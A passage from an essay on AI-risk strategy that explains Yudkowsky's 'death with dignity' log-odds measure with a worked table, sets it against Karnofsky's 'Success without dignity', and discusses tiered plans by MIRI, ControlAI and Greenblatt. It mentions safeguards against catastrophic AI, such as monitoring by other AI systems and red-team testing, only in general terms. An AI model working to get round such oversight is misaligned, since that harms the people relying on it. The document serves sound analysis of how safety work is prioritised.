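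It therefore makes sense for a group to ask for a large end, but it is much less safe to prepare for nothing else. The only drawback for MIRI and ControlAI of keeping Greenblatt's lower plans in reserve would be that opponents might treat those plans as their real demand. The simplest way to avoid this is for some groups to press for a treaty while others work out what to do without one. The field is already divided roughly this way, though nobody seems to have planned it.

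### Counting better odds as success

Some writers have proposed that another way to live with a very large gap is to stop treating success as all or nothing. Yudkowsky did this in a half-joking April 2022 post announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He thought humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence was close to zero. He feared that people who believe this either give up or talk themselves into a desperate scheme, so he suggested they try to improve the odds and take some pride in each improvement.

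He measured dignity on a scale of log odds. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity:

bits gained = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds)

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| From 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| From 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.58 |
| From 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.08 |

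The scale suits someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless. Going from 1 to 2 per cent barely shows on a chart that runs up to 100, but it doubles the odds, and several such doublings would add up to a real chance.

The end hasn't changed, because a higher chance of survival always means more bits. When two actions have known effects on the same starting chance, both scales rank them the same way. The rankings can differ when the result is uncertain. Suppose one project would certainly raise the chance from 1 to 2 per cent, while another has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 30 per cent and otherwise does nothing. The riskier project gives an average chance of 3.9 per cent, nearly twice the safe project's 2 per cent. But its average gain is only 0.54 bits, against 1.01 for the safe project, so someone who adds up expected dignity would choose the worse project.

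Averaging the chances before converting to bits fixes this and gives the long shot 2 bits. Greenblatt's guesses show the same problem on a larger scale. Moving from Plan D to Plan C and from Plan C to Plan A are each worth about 1.7 bits, although the first move prevents nearly twice as many catastrophes. Counting progress in bits is good for morale, but it is a poor way to decide where to spend the next million dollars.

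Holden Karnofsky's "Success without dignity" (2023) takes its title from Yudkowsky's post but is considerably more hopeful. Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, imagined humanity avoiding catastrophe without ever having an adequate plan. Companies would use fairly simple safeguards, such as careful training, checks by other AI systems and tests that try to make models misbehave, and these would be enough, partly through luck. He didn't predict this outcome or recommend relying on it. He argued that if the problem's difficulty is unknown, modest extra effort might determine whether catastrophe is avoided.

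He too aims to avoid catastrophe, but he lowers the standard a plan must meet before it is worth carrying out. In Lykke's terms, he accepts that the stool tilts and wants people to reduce the tilt wherever they can, without waiting until they can level it. Yudkowsky would object that simple safeguards look sufficient only to someone who underestimates how hard the problem is. Neither can settle in advance how hard it is, and the right amount of effort to put into modest measures depends on the answer.

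Both versions share a weakness with "options" as an objective for American defence, since it is hard to fail at improving the odds. Nobody can observe the chance of survival, so almost any group can claim that its project raised it a little. A group that adopts better odds as its goal also needs a goal that outsiders can check, such as getting a company to use a safeguard or a parliament to pass a law. MIRI adopted one within two years of Yudkowsky's post, when it committed itself to an international halt, because outsiders can see whether governments agree to that.
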